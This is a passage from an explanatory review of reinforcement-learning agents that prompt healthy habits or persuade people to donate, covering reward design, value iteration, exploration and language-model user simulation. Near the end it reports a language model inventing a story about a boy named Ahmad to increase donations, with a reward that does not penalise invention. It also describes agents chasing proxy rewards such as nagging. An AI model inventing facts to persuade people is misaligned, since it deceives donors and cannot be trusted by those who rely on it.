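The Oralytics agent is a type of contextual bandit, so its designers used the reward to account for the effect of today's prompt on later ones. They had too little data on each user, and the data were too noisy, to learn this effect with a full MDP. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) starts from a measure of brushing quality, which is the seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard. Dentists recommend brushing for 120 seconds, and the paper caps the measure at 180 so that the agent does not encourage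 people to brush too much.

The reward is brushing quality minus any penalties for sending a prompt. One penalty of 100 applies if the person has lately been brushing well (more than 111 seconds) and has received prompts more than half the time. Another penalty of 100 applies if the person has received prompts more than 80% of the time, however well they brush. Both can apply at once. Recent days count for more than earlier ones. After testing different values in simulations, the team planned to set each penalty at 100.

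The table shows how this works for someone who gets a prompt and then brushes for 130 seconds, pressing too hard for 10 of them. Brushing quality is 120 in every row.

| Recent brushing quality | Recent prompts | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds | 60% of the time | 0 | 120 |
| 115 seconds | 60% of the time | 100 | 20 |
| 80 seconds | 85% of the time | 100 | 20 |
| 115 seconds | 85% of the time | 200 | −80 |

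If the agent had sent nothing and the person had brushed equally well, the reward would have been 120 each time. A penalty of 100 nearly rules out sending a prompt, since the prompt would have to add 100 seconds of good brushing to offset the penalty.

In simulations, the agents trained without any cost did worst, even though the researchers judged all agents on brushing quality alone. This result depends heavily on how they built the simulated users. Their brushing data came from 13 people who had received no prompts, so they had to assume how much prompts help and how quickly people tire of them. They made the simulated users less responsive at the same thresholds that trigger the cost. The simulations therefore show that the cost helps if people tire of prompts as the designers expected, but they can't show whether real people tire that way.

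### What the Oralytics agent learned

The team ran Oralytics from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, each of whom took part for 70 days. The prompts used ideas such as reciprocity and curiosity. The analysis included 72 patients because an engineering fault spoiled the data of the other seven.

Trella and colleagues tested whether the agent had learned anything or had only picked up noise. During the trial, its estimate of the benefit of a prompt rose for mornings when the person had recently averaged about 28 seconds of good brushing, had received prompts 45% of the time and had not opened the app the day before. The researchers reran the trial 500 times on simulated patients for whom prompts had no benefit on such mornings. The estimates in these runs looked much the same, so the apparent learning was probably chance.

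Two other patterns passed the test. Prompts helped in the evening when the person had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app. They did not help in the morning when the person had brushed for about 100 seconds, received prompts 45% of the time and opened the app. It makes sense that someone already doing well needs no reminder.

However, the second pattern may be partly due to how the designers defined the reward. The agent estimates the reward after the penalty has been subtracted. A person who brushes for 100 seconds and receives prompts 45% of the time is just below the planned thresholds for the penalty, 111 seconds and 50%, but a linear model can still apply part of the penalty to people just below the thresholds.

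These results concern what the agent learned, and the team left the effect on dental health to a separate analysis. Everyone in the trial received the intervention, so there was no untreated group for comparison. Because the agent decided partly at random whether to send a prompt, the researchers can still compare occasions with and without one. This can show whether a prompt improves the next brushing, but not whether ten weeks of prompts leave people with better habits.

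### When the reward and the goal diverge

Reported effort, a day's steps and two minutes of brushing are all proxy outcomes. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a review of the field, finds that rewards in such work are often short-term proxies, and treats the effect on lasting health as a separate question. An agent searches for actions that raise the proxy, including actions that do nothing for health.

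The wish to please can also affect how much effort users report. Sam complimented users who reported a lot of effort and expressed empathy to the others, which gave people a reason to exaggerate. Albers and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on what they reported, which removes a financial motive but not the social one. If everyone added a point to their rating, the ranking of the appeals would stay the same, but an appeal that changes the report without changing the effort could distort it. For example, a smoker whom Sam has just reminded of the decision to quit might be more embarrassed to admit having done nothing, and the agent would then wrongly learn that the reminder works.

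Measuring behaviour avoids this problem, but it isn't always possible. No sensor can detect whether a smoker has put a written rule about not smoking where they will see it every day. Sensors also measure only part of what matters. In PEARL, the agent may receive a negative reward when a user responds to a notification by cycling instead of walking.

Missing answers can mislead an agent even more. Sam learned an appeal's reward only if the user came back and reported on the activity. Of the 760 people who started the first session, 518 completed the fifth. Some of the others missed deadlines or failed attention checks, but some may have left because they disliked the coach.

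Suppose Sam uses a pushy appeal on 100 people, of whom 80 return and report an average effort of 6. It uses a gentler appeal on another 100, of whom 95 return and report an average of 5.8. An agent that learns only from the reports will prefer the pushy appeal. If the people who did not return made no effort, the averages across each full group are 4.8 and 5.5, and the gentler appeal is better.

Counting every missing report as zero would also be wrong, since some people do the activity and then forget the session. Step counters have the same problem. If a program treats a day when the Fitbit was left on its charger as a day without steps, the reward is −1, the same as for someone who spent the day in bed. In PEARL, Lee and colleagues found that data were not missing purely at random. Zhao warns that a missing response may indicate disengagement and should not be treated as neutral.

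The attitudes of people who stay can also change. Albers and colleagues suspect that many users began with high hopes for Sam and later lost interest. The policies came from the first two sessions, so they may have suited enthusiastic beginners better than the people who used the coach in sessions three and four.

The damage can also come after the period that the reward covers. Suppose a nagging message adds 500 steps to a PEARL user's usual 5,000 a day, and a friendly one adds 300. The rewards are 0.10 and 0.06, so a bandit will choose to nag. If the user gets tired of this and turns notifications off after ten days, nagging has produced 5,000 extra steps, whereas the friendly message, sent every day for the full 60 days, would have produced 18,000. Planning ahead helps only if the agent looks far enough ahead. With the discount factor used for Sam, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about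 20% of its value, and one thirty steps ahead for less than 1%.

Zhao recommends that researchers recompute the policy under different definitions of the reward and report what changes. If a small change in the definition leads to a very different policy, there is a problem with the reward, and the researchers have not yet found the best policy. Users in Sam's study also rated how much the conversations had motivated them, from −10 to 10, which provides a second measure for such a test. In two of the four versions of the algorithm, average effort fell slightly once the algorithm began choosing the appeals, while the motivation rating rose by about 0.4. These changes are small and may be noise, but an agent rewarded for motivation could have learned a different policy from one rewarded for effort.

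Zhao also advises against using the reward to enforce absolute limits. Albers and colleagues give the example of an appeal that is likely to work but lowers the person's self-efficacy. A large enough gain in effort will outweigh any penalty the designers subtract from the reward for this, so to rule the appeal out they have to remove it from the list of actions.

### Learning from distant outcomes

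Another approach is to drop the short-term reward and judge a whole policy by the outcome at the end. Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie (2026), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes*, developed a method to do this with data from trials that randomise prompts many times per person. They argue that substance use at six months often matters more than use the next day, and that researchers have little guidance on how steeply to discount later rewards. Their example is MARS, a ten-day trial in which people trying to stop smoking could be randomised up to six times a day to receive a prompt or none.

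The method estimates what the average final outcome would have been under a different policy for choosing prompts. It gives more weight to participants whose prompts happened to resemble what that policy would have sent. If the trial sent prompts half the time and the new policy would send them 80% of the time, each prompt a participant received multiplies their weight by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each occasion without a prompt multiplies it by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

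Multiplying these factors over 60 decisions gives participants very different weights. Someone who received 30 prompts has a weight of about 0.0000015, and someone who received 40 has a weight of about 1.6, a million times as much. Fewer than one participant in 100 would get 40 or more prompts by chance, so a handful of people would determine the result.

Wolf and colleagues reduce the problem by blending the new policy with the trial's own probabilities, most strongly at the early decisions. This keeps the early factors close to 1, but the method then evaluates a slightly different policy from the one the researchers care about. They tested it on simulated smokers whose mood and access to cigarettes varied. In a simulated randomised trial with 1,000 people and 50 decisions each, blending cut the error in finding the best policy by about three quarters for one version of the method.

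The method covers a choice between two options, such as whether to send a prompt, and would need to be extended to choose among five appeals. It also gets only one outcome from each person, whereas Sam collected up to four effort ratings and PEARL collected a step count every day. Researchers still have to obtain that outcome from people who stopped using the app, or the final result will have the same gaps as the short-term rewards.

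## How a policy is learned from recorded interactions

Each interaction with a persuasion agent is recorded as the person's state, the agent's action, the reward and the person's next state. For example, one of Sam's records might show that a smoker doubted being able to do the activity, Sam asked for an if-then plan, the reward was −0.3, and the smoker was more confident three days later. Designers turn these records into a policy by estimating what each action tends to lead to and then calculating which action is best in each state.

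### From records to a policy

Take an invented coach with only two states, low and high confidence. Its log contains ten records for each of these combinations:

| State | Action | Average reward | High confidence next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Commitment | 0.1 | 1 of 10 |
| Low confidence | Action planning | −0.1 | 7 of 10 |
| High confidence | Best available action | 0.4 | 8 of 10 |

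The average reward estimates an action's immediate reward. The last column gives the transition probabilities, which are the chances of each state coming next. For people with low confidence, the estimated probability of moving to high confidence is 0.1 after commitment and 0.7 after planning. They try less hard this week after planning than after commitment, but they usually end up more confident.

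An action's Q-value is its average reward plus 0.85 times the expected value of the next state, and a state's value is the highest Q-value available in it. Because these values depend on each other, a method called value iteration starts with both states' values at zero, then repeatedly recalculates the Q-values and state values from the latest results.

| Round | Q-value of commitment (low) | Q-value of planning (low) | Value of low confidence | Value of high confidence |
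|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Final | 1.42 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.05 |

In round 2, for example, the Q-value of planning is −0.1 + 0.85 × (0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.10) = 0.16. Each round adds one more future decision to the calculation. A coach with one or two decisions left should therefore use commitment, and a coach with three or more should use planning. After about 35 rounds the values are within 0.01 of their final level.

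The final 1.42 is the expected total from using commitment once and choosing the best action from then on. An agent that always takes the larger immediate reward uses commitment every time confidence is low, so its expected total from a low-confidence state is 1.09. The wrong choice lowers the expected total by 0.08 if made once and by 0.41 if made every time.

The answer depends on the discount factor, and commitment would be the better choice with any factor below 0.625. It also depends on very few people. If four of the ten planners had become confident instead of seven, commitment would be slightly better. Even when the true probability is 0.7, about one in twenty sets of ten records will contain four or fewer planners who became confident.

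### What 516 records could tell Sam

Sam had about 13 records for each combination of state and action, so its designers faced the same problem. After the study, Albers and colleagues checked how much it mattered. They ran value iteration on all 2,366 records and treated the results as correct. Then they drew random subsets of 25 to 2,300 records, 100 times for each size, and compared the results from each subset with those from the full set.

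With 516 records, the estimated Q-values were wrong by 0.68 on average, less than a third of the error with 25 records. This error is still large, because rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.85 limit Q-values to between −6.7 and 6.7. But the actions that looked best on 516 records were worth only 0.08 less, on average, than the actions that were truly best. An agent can choose well even when its Q-values are far off, because an error that raises every action's Q-value equally doesn't change their order, and picking the wrong one of two nearly tied actions loses little value.

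The figure of 0.08 makes the result look somewhat better than it is. The "truth" used for comparison came from the same records as the subsets, and even all 2,366 records provide only about 59 per combination. The figure also measures the loss from a single wrong choice followed by perfect ones. In the invented example, a mistake that lost 0.08 when made once lost five times as much when the agent kept making it. And if Sam's five appeals work about equally well, almost any way of choosing among them will produce a small loss.

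### When a bandit is enough

In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, a survey of these methods, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a contextual bandit as an MDP that ends after one decision. Setting the discount factor to zero has the same effect, because the second term of every Q-value disappears and the agent compares actions only by their average immediate reward.

Ignoring future rewards does no harm if the actions don't affect the next state, or all affect it in the same way. For example, if commitment and planning were equally likely to make people confident, commitment would be the right choice however far ahead the agent looked. Gazi and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold for a program that makes many decisions about the same person. A bandit can still do better when records are scarce, because errors in the estimated transition probabilities carry over into every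 Q-value. Designers can also compromise by choosing a smaller discount factor, which gives steadier estimates but favours actions that bring rewards soon.

The length of the programme matters too. A discount factor of 0.85 means looking roughly 1/(1 − 0.85), or 6.7, decisions ahead, but Sam's learned policies chose the appeals only in sessions three to five, and the researchers found out how much effort followed for just two of those. A policy that gave up some effort at first to make a smoker more confident later had very little time to make up for the lost effort. This may be one reason why the versions that planned ahead did not clearly outperform the others.

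### Ways to explore

Sam's approach, random appeals followed by a frozen policy, is called explore-then-commit. An epsilon-greedy agent never stops exploring. It usually takes the action that looks best, but with a small probability, epsilon, it picks at random from all the actions. With five actions and an epsilon of 0.2, it takes the best-looking action with probability 0.84 (0.8 plus a fifth of 0.2) and each of the others with probability 0.04. Its weakness is that, even after thousands of records, it tries a hopeless action as often as one that is nearly as good as the best.

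With Thompson sampling, an agent explores more when it is less certain which action is best. It chooses each action with the probability that the action is the best one, given the data so far. If it estimates that a message adds 0.10 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.20, the probability that the true benefit is above zero is about 69%, so it sends the message 69% of the time. If more data leave the estimate at 0.10 but shrink the standard deviation to 0.05, it sends the message 98% of the time. The agents in DIAMANTE and HeartSteps both used this method.

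Upper-confidence-bound algorithms also use uncertainty, but they don't choose actions at random. They add a bonus to each action's estimated reward, with larger bonuses for actions they know less about, and choose the action with the highest total. Two people with identical histories would therefore get identical messages, which makes it harder for researchers to determine afterwards what effect the messages had.

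### HeartSteps and the cost of one more message

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the agent in the app's second version, made for people with mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, the agent decides whether to send a walking suggestion suited to the person's surroundings. The reward is the logarithm of the steps in the next 30 minutes, so going from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If the phone's sensors indicate that the person may be driving, the agent sends nothing.

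The first version had sent suggestions at random to 37 inactive but healthy adults for six weeks. In those data, suggestions had less effect on people who had recently received many, and their later rewards were also lower. An ordinary bandit would not account for this and would send too many suggestions, but, as in Oralytics, the data on each person were too sparse and noisy to fit a full MDP.

Liao and colleagues therefore let suggestions affect the future only through a number they call the dosage. At each decision time, the program multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the person has received a suggestion since the last decision. Each suggestion's contribution halves in just under three days. If someone receives a suggestion every time, the dosage climbs towards 20.

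Every night, the program runs value iteration on this small model to estimate how much one more suggestion would reduce future reward at each dosage. The agent then sends a suggestion with a probability equal to the chance that its immediate benefit exceeds that loss. With the earlier estimated benefit of 0.10 and standard deviation of 0.20, a future loss of 0.15 lowers the probability from 69% to 40%. The designers also kept the probability between 10% and 80% so that the agent would continue to explore and researchers could reuse the data.

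The model has to predict how much a person would walk without a suggestion, and it may get this wrong, for instance because habits change with the seasons. To keep such errors from biasing the estimated benefit of a suggestion, the designers used a technique called action centring. The model codes each decision as 1 (sent) or 0 (not sent), then subtracts the probability of sending. If that probability was 0.3, a sent suggestion counts as 0.7 and an unsent one as −0.3. These numbers average zero, so the errors cancel out over many decisions.

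In simulations based on the first version's data, this agent received more reward than ordinary Thompson sampling for 29 of the 37 participants. The researchers tried discount factors from 0 to 0.95, and 0.9 did best in all three rounds of testing. However, the simulation modelled people with the same kind of equations the agent uses, which favours the agent.

In an early pilot with eight people, seven walked more after decision times than they had in their first week, before the suggestions began, but the pilot had no comparison group. The eighth did not respond to suggestions, yet the agent still sent them with a probability of 20–40%. Another participant responded well at first, but the estimated benefit started to fall around 10 July, and the agent began to hold back suggestions only on 16 July. Liao and colleagues concluded that the correction for delayed effects reacted too slowly.

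### Learning or luck

In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) checked whether the HeartSteps agent had really learned about its 91 users, using the kind of test that the Oralytics team later used. For 18 of the 63 users with enough data, the agent's forecasts nearly always favoured the same action. That action was sending a suggestion for 17 of them and sending nothing for one.

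Of 500 simulated trials in which suggestions had no effect, about a fifth produced a total at least as extreme as 18, so the total alone is weak evidence. But none produced 17 or more people for whom sending a suggestion looked better. Considered individually, 13 of the 18 patterns were unlikely to be due to chance.

For most of these people, the agent had learned only that suggestions help, and a fixed rule could act on that as well. The way forecasts changed with circumstances is better evidence of personalisation. For 39 of 60 users, forecasts differed consistently depending on whether the person's steps at that time of day had been steady or variable over the past week, and in most cases the agent favoured sending when they had been steady. Forecasts also varied with location. Ghosh and colleagues found fewer such patterns for app use than chance alone would produce, although the team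 had expected it to matter too. These comparisons don't show whether people walked more than they would have with randomly timed suggestions.

### Fatigue, habit and what earlier trials can teach

The dosage counts suggestions regardless of how people respond to them. A person who follows ten suggestions has the same dosage as one who swipes away ten, even though the first may be forming a habit and the second may be about to delete the app.

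In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026) give each person a level of engagement, which determines how likely the person is to follow a recommendation. The next day's level depends on today's level, whether the agent made a recommendation and whether the person followed it. Earlier models of habituation, the weakening of people's response to a repeated message, instead assumed that each type of message becomes less effective with use and recovers when it isn't used.

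Suppose, using invented numbers, that the burden of each recommendation lowers a person's engagement by 0.3, and following one raises it by 0.5. A recommendation increases engagement on average only if the person is more than 60% likely to follow it. Someone who follows 73% of recommendations gains an average of 0.065 from each one, which builds a habit, while someone who follows 27% loses an average of 0.165. Further recommendations would drive the second person away, so the agent should send none until that person's engagement recovers.

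The researchers' algorithm learns these effects separately for each person and plans with value iteration. They tested it on simulated patients whose characteristics came from a trial about sitting less at work. For some types of patient, choosing whatever worked best at the moment was good enough. Planning helped most in the worst cases, where the algorithm's reward fell short of an ideal policy's by only a third to a half as much as the next-best method's did. The method assumes that the program can measure engagement every day, for example by asking people. This is a demanding assumption, because people who are tired of an app are the least likely to answer its questions.

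An agent that learns from one person at a time also needs a starting estimate for the first weeks. This estimate, called a prior, can come from an earlier trial, and the agent revises it as data come in. For HeartSteps, Liao and colleagues used the first version's estimate for each feature that had a statistically significant effect. For the other features, they set the starting estimate to zero and halved the standard deviation, so that these features would influence the agent only if a person's own data gave strong evidence.

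In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely even more on earlier data in their design for ADAPT, a trial scheduled to start in autumn 2026. The agent will decide twice a day, Monday to Saturday, whether to send an activity suggestion. Its reward will come once a week, from a questionnaire about how the person feels about being active. For each of the 75 participants, the agent will make up to 432 decisions over 36 weeks but receive at most 36 rewards.

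To work out which of the 12 decisions in a week deserve credit, the team drew a causal diagram based on experts' beliefs. In one chain, a suggestion makes people look forward to activity and walk more, which improves how they feel about activity by the end of the week. In another, too many suggestions make the app seem less useful, which affects people's feelings a week later. The agent can therefore learn from steps and app use during the week instead of waiting for the questionnaire. The team estimates the prior from an earlier randomised trial. The part that tracks how useful people find the app stays fixed, because one person's data would be too sparse to improve it.

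Priors and causal diagrams both reduce the data an agent needs by building in assumptions, and they do harm when those assumptions are wrong. The first HeartSteps participants were healthy and the next ones had raised blood pressure, so an estimate from the first group might not fit the second. A confident prior would take many weeks of contrary data to overturn. Gazi and colleagues knew of no deployed agent that had used a causal diagram to learn faster, so the benefit of these diagrams to real users is still untested.

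### Learning from other people's records

HeartSteps makes up to 450 decisions per person over 90 days, so it can learn about each person separately. Sam received at most four effort ratings from each person, so it had to pool records from many people.

Pooling users' records makes estimates steadier but pulls them towards the average, so an appeal that helps half the users and puts off the other half can seem to have no effect. Partial pooling is a compromise that gives more weight to a person's own records or those of similar people.

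The most elaborate version of Sam weighted each record by how similar the person in it was to the present user, based on five personality traits and readiness to exercise. Albers and colleagues gave the most similar pair of people a similarity of 1 and the least similar pair 0. Suppose two people got the same appeal in the same state. The reward was 0.6 for the first, whose similarity to the present user is 0.9, and −0.2 for the second, whose similarity is 0.3. The plain average is 0.2, but the weighted average is (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × −0.2) / 1.2 = 0.4. For one smoker whose policy the researchers published, the weighting changed the chosen appeal in two of the eight states.

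When an agent keeps learning from all participants during a trial, as PEARL's did, one person's response alters the messages that others receive, so their records are not independent. Gazi and colleagues warn that ordinary statistical methods, which assume independence, are generally invalid for such data. Sam's designers avoided this problem by freezing the policies.

Some algorithms also become unstable when their model of the reward is too simple, as it nearly always is. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2026) shows that if a popular upper-confidence-bound algorithm assumes, for example, a straight-line relationship where the real one is curved, its choices can keep swinging back and forth or settle differently each time the same trial is run. Algorithms that change their probabilities smoothly, instead of switching abruptly to whichever action is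 ahead, are more stable.

### Testing a new policy on old records

Off-policy evaluation lets designers estimate how well a new policy would work before they try it on anyone, using records collected under a different policy. The simplest method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to records that the new policy would have produced more often than the policy that collected them.

Suppose the invented coach used commitment with probability 0.8 and planning with probability 0.2 whenever confidence was low. Ten records contain eight uses of commitment, with an average reward of 0.1, and two uses of planning, with an average reward of −0.1. The average over all ten is 0.06. A new policy would reverse the probabilities, so each planning record gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each commitment record gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The new policy's estimated average reward is (8 × 0.25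 × 0.1 + 2 × 4 × −0.1) / 10 = −0.06.

The new policy looks worse because the calculation covers only one decision and leaves out the gain in confidence. To include later rewards, researchers multiply the weights from successive decisions, which causes a few participants to dominate the result in long trials like the one Wolf and colleagues studied. Even for one decision, the estimate depends heavily on individual participants. The two planners supply eight-tenths of the total weight, and if one of them had earned 0.5 instead of −0.1, the estimate would rise from −0.06 to 0.18.

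Another approach is to model rewards and transitions, as Sam's designers did, and use the model to calculate the new policy's value. This estimate is less erratic, but it is wrong if the model is wrong. Doubly robust methods start with the model's prediction and use the weighted records to correct it. Given enough data, they give the right answer if either the model or the recorded probabilities are correct.

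Importance sampling works only if the program recorded each action's probability when choosing it, and if every action the new policy might take had some chance of being chosen. If the old coach never asked for a plan, weighting the data can't show what a plan would have done. HeartSteps' lower limit of 10% on these probabilities means that no single decision can get a weight above 10. Gazi and colleagues describe two cautious ways to learn a policy when an action is rare in the logged data. One uses a deliberately low estimate of the action's value, and the other keeps the new policy close to the old one.

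### Logs in which nobody randomised

Many health programs have years of recorded messages that a counsellor or a fixed rule chose. An agent could learn from these records, but they may be confounded in the same way as the Hong Kong counselling chats.

In a hypothetical group of 200 smokers, half are under stress. Planning raises everyone's effort by one point, from 3 to 4 for stressed people and from 7 to 8 for the rest. A counsellor who thinks stressed people need more structure asks 80 of them to make a plan, but only 20 of the others. The average reported effort is 4.8 among the 100 people who made a plan and 6.2 among the 100 who didn't. An agent that learned from these records would estimate that planning lowers effort by 1.4 points and would stop asking people to plan.

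If the log recorded stress, the agent could compare stressed people with each other and find the true effect. If it didn't, more records would make the estimate more precise but still wrong. Švihrová and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis in such cases, which calculates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to influence both the choice of action and the outcome to explain away a result. Researchers can use this to judge how easily such a factor could overturn the result, but not to find out whether one exists.

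The same doubt applies when people choose their own behaviour. *Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions* (Lin, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses months of step counts and repeated health measurements from All of Us, a large American research programme, to learn how a person should distribute daily steps over a period. Its algorithm outperforms earlier ones in simulations. But the participants in All of Us decided for themselves how much to walk, and people with heart failure walk less because they are ill. An algorithm could wrongly attribute healthier participants' good health to their walking, and recommend long walks to people who can't manage them. A trial that assigned step goals at random would remove this problem, because illness could not influence which goal a person got.

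## Training on simulated people

Random assignment gives an agent reliable records, but they are slow to collect. The designers of a new coach must also choose its state, actions and reward before they have any records. Albers, de Groot and colleagues point out in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) that theories of behaviour are rarely detailed enough to settle these choices. Testing every option on real people is costly, and the worse options can harm the people who receive them.

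Developers therefore often try an agent on simulated users first. The simulated users for HeartSteps and Oralytics came from equations based on earlier participants' data, which a new programme may not have. A large language model can simulate a user without such data because it has learned from text how people talk about smoking or exercise, but it may not be able to predict what they do.

### Asking a language model what a smoker would do

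Albers and colleagues tested this with records from four earlier studies: Sam's appeals, Mel's activities, a smoking-cessation coach that could add feedback from a human, and an app that suggested coping challenges for mental well-being. They used five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In each prompt, they asked the model to imagine being a user in a certain state who receives a certain action. In the feedback study, for example, the user might be a smoker who feels confident but sees little importance in preparing to quit, and the action might be a message from a human coach. They asked for the reward, such as the effort the smoker would put into the next activity, in one prompt and for the smoker's next state in another.

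Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers considerably, so the researchers used ten versions of each prompt. They generated 500 records per action, computed a policy from them and tested it on simulated users built from the real records. The evaluation therefore relied on real behaviour, but the researchers did not test the policies on new people.

The researchers also gave the prediction task to human raters, recruited from a university's student pool and through convenience sampling. Each rater predicted outcomes for 32 combinations of state and action. If the raters did as badly as the models, the task itself was probably hard.

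Only one generated policy came close to the best policy learned from real data. The largest model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, produced it for the feedback study. That study had only two actions, giving feedback or not, so even a random guess would be right half the time.

The results for Sam's appeals were much worse. Every model's policy beat the worst possible one, but so would choosing appeals at random. Only one of the five models predicted Sam's rewards and transitions better than simple rules, such as assuming that everyone makes an average effort. The human raters did worse than these rules.

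Across the four studies, 40 to 200 real records per action were enough to estimate rewards and transitions more accurately than any model or the raters did. Sam's designers had about 103 records per action, within that range, when they computed its first policies.

Generating more records did not close the gap, and accuracy hardly improved beyond about 200 records per action. As with confounded logs, adding records doesn't correct an error they all share, such as too much optimism about people. In one published example, a user rated the importance of preparing to quit at 0 and their confidence at 3, and Llama predicted that an activity and a feedback message would raise these to 4 and 5 within three days. A coach's designers would hope for such a result, but one example is weak evidence that the predictions are too optimistic.

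Longer prompts and step-by-step reasoning had no consistent benefit. Adding five or ten real records to the prompt generally improved predictions of the next state but worsened reward predictions in the feedback study.

Albers and colleagues think other models are unlikely to do much better, because the best ones already match the raters. They attribute the remaining error to the difference between imagining a behaviour and doing it. But the raters came from a student pool and may know little about how smokers respond to a coach, so matching them may not be the best a model can do. The five models also date from 2024, so the test is worth repeating with current ones. For now, generated records are most useful as a starting point that real records soon replace.

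### A strategy for every turn

Sam chooses one appeal per session. In an open conversation, an agent can choose a new strategy every time it replies, and its best first move may be a question that doesn't persuade the person but reveals which objection to answer later. The state is the whole conversation so far. Almost every conversation is different, so an agent can't simply average the rewards that followed the same state.

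Much of this research uses a collection of conversations about charity from *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019). The researchers paired online workers at random and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay for the task to Save the Children. The 1,017 conversations averaged about ten turns, and 54% of the people being persuaded donated. The researchers labelled 300 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies, including logical appeals, emotional appeals and "foot-in-the-door" (starting with a small request).

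Only one strategy, explaining how to donate, was significantly associated with donating across all participants. As with the praise in the Hong Kong counselling chats, the decision may have come first, because people who have decided to give are more likely to ask how. Emotional appeals were associated with donations from extroverts, but the study's ten strategies and 23 psychological traits make 230 pairs, of which about 12 would pass the usual test of significance by chance. Wang and colleagues warn against reading too much into these results.

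The study also compared promises with donations, which participants entered privately after the chat. Of 236 people who agreed to donate in the labelled conversations, 88 gave nothing and another 22 gave less than they had promised.

### Inventing other ways the conversation could have gone

The original conversations show only what happened after the strategy the persuader actually used. In *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies*, Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues (2025) simulated what might have happened after other strategies. They first used a causal-discovery algorithm, which infers possible causes from statistical patterns, to find which replies lead persuaders to use which strategies. For instance, it linked a negative reaction to the request with a logical appeal. A neural network then generated what the other person might have replied if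 the persuader had used the linked strategy, and an RL algorithm learned from these simulated exchanges.

In one real conversation, the persuader used the foot-in-the-door technique on a reluctant person, who gave $0.05. When a logical appeal and a generated reply were substituted, a model trained on the original conversations predicted a donation of $1.00. The same model was also used to evaluate the whole system.

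The method's predicted donations totalled $508.78, compared with the $477.62 that people actually gave. A model that overestimated donations by 6.5% would account for the entire gain. A fairer comparison is with the same method using randomly chosen alternatives, for which the model predicted $496.15. The causal links show only how human persuaders tend to respond to reluctance. Those responses may not work, so the RL step has to find out which ones raise donations.

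*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) describes a later system in which a language model plays the donor. The agent chooses among 27 strategies, although 17 are moves such as greeting or thanking the donor. At every turn, it estimates the donor's personality from the latest exchange as a list of 81 numbers and adds this to the state. The reward combines agreement, the amount donated and a penalty if the donor changes their mind. Agents that used the personality estimates generally earned more reward, and the penalty reduced predicted changes of mind.

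Trained models again scored success, but they predicted it poorly. The agreement model explained about 1.5% of the variation in real conversations, not clearly more than zero, yet agreement had a weight of 40% in the reward. The donation model explained about 16% and the change-of-mind model about 6%. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that errors in these models may have affected what the agent learned.

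The simulated donor also made mistakes. In the paper's sample conversation, the agent asks how much the donor would like to give. The donor replies as if it were the fundraiser, asking whether $2 would feel comfortable and explaining how many children that could feed. The system labels this reply as the donor naming an amount. An agent that learns from such exchanges may get credit for a donation the donor never offered.

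### Rewriting conversations in hindsight

Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, reasoned that it is easier to see what a persuader should have said after reading the other person's response. Their method gives a finished conversation to a language model, which picks three places where the persuader could have done better and suggests new lines. A second model continues the conversation from one of these lines, and another model estimates the resulting donation. The researchers used this method to expand the data fivefold, then trained an agent with an RL method that discourages actions rarely seen in the data.

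The second model, which plays the donor, had to be trained on human conversations first, because ordinary language models were too agreeable and too formal in that role. A "hard" version was also trained on the quarter of conversations with the lowest rewards, so that the agent would practise on simulated donors who resist.

The first model could also suggest untrue things. One line it suggested described a boy named Ahmad in Syria who could now go to school safely, an example the model had apparently invented. A reward based only on donations does not penalise such inventions.

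Unlike Zeng and colleagues, this team tested its agent on people. Fifteen users talked to the agents and could keep whatever money they did not agree to donate. The researchers also ran 400 conversations per agent with donors simulated by GPT-3.5, each with one of four personalities. The table gives the average reward, based on the amount the donor agreed to give.

| Agent | Real users | Simulated users |
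|---|---|---|
| RL on rewritten conversations | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| RL on conversations invented from scratch | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted to pick a strategy each turn | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted to search several turns ahead | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Imitation of the best rewritten conversations | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Imitation of the best human conversations | 0.31 | 0.42 |

The new agent earned more than twice as much as GPT-3.5 prompted to pick a strategy when the donors were simulated, but 12% more when they were real people. Its lead over the second-best agent was 0.21 in simulation and 0.05 with people, and rewards varied so much between conversations that 0.05 could easily be chance. The researchers would have needed roughly 3,000 conversations with each agent to reliably detect a difference that small. Hong and colleagues suggest that their agent did better in simulation because it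 handles sceptics well and half the simulated donors were unfriendly or sceptical. If so, the size of its advantage depends on the mix of personalities the researchers chose.

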